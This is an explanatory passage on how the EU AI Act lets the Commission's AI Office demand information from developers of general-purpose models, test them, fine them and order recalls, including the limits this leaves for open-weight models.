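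The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, a legal right to this kind of access to general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may test the model if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline.

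Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to provide the access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This duty has no general security exception for the developer, although the officials who receive the information must keep it confidential. The risk is easier to accept than in a duty to serve competitors, because the recipients are few, they do not sell rival products, and the developer can keep the weights. Article 92 does not mention weights, so a demand for a copy would probably be disputed.

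Evaluators without these powers still depend on what developers offer. RUSI points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI also found developers reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Developers may fear that the results of a test meant to improve a model will be used as evidence against them.

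Once an open-weight model's weights are public, evaluators can download them without permission, but so can attackers, and a warning then comes too late to stop the model from spreading. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That would remove it from the developer's own site but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The Act does not require the AI Office to test a model before its release.
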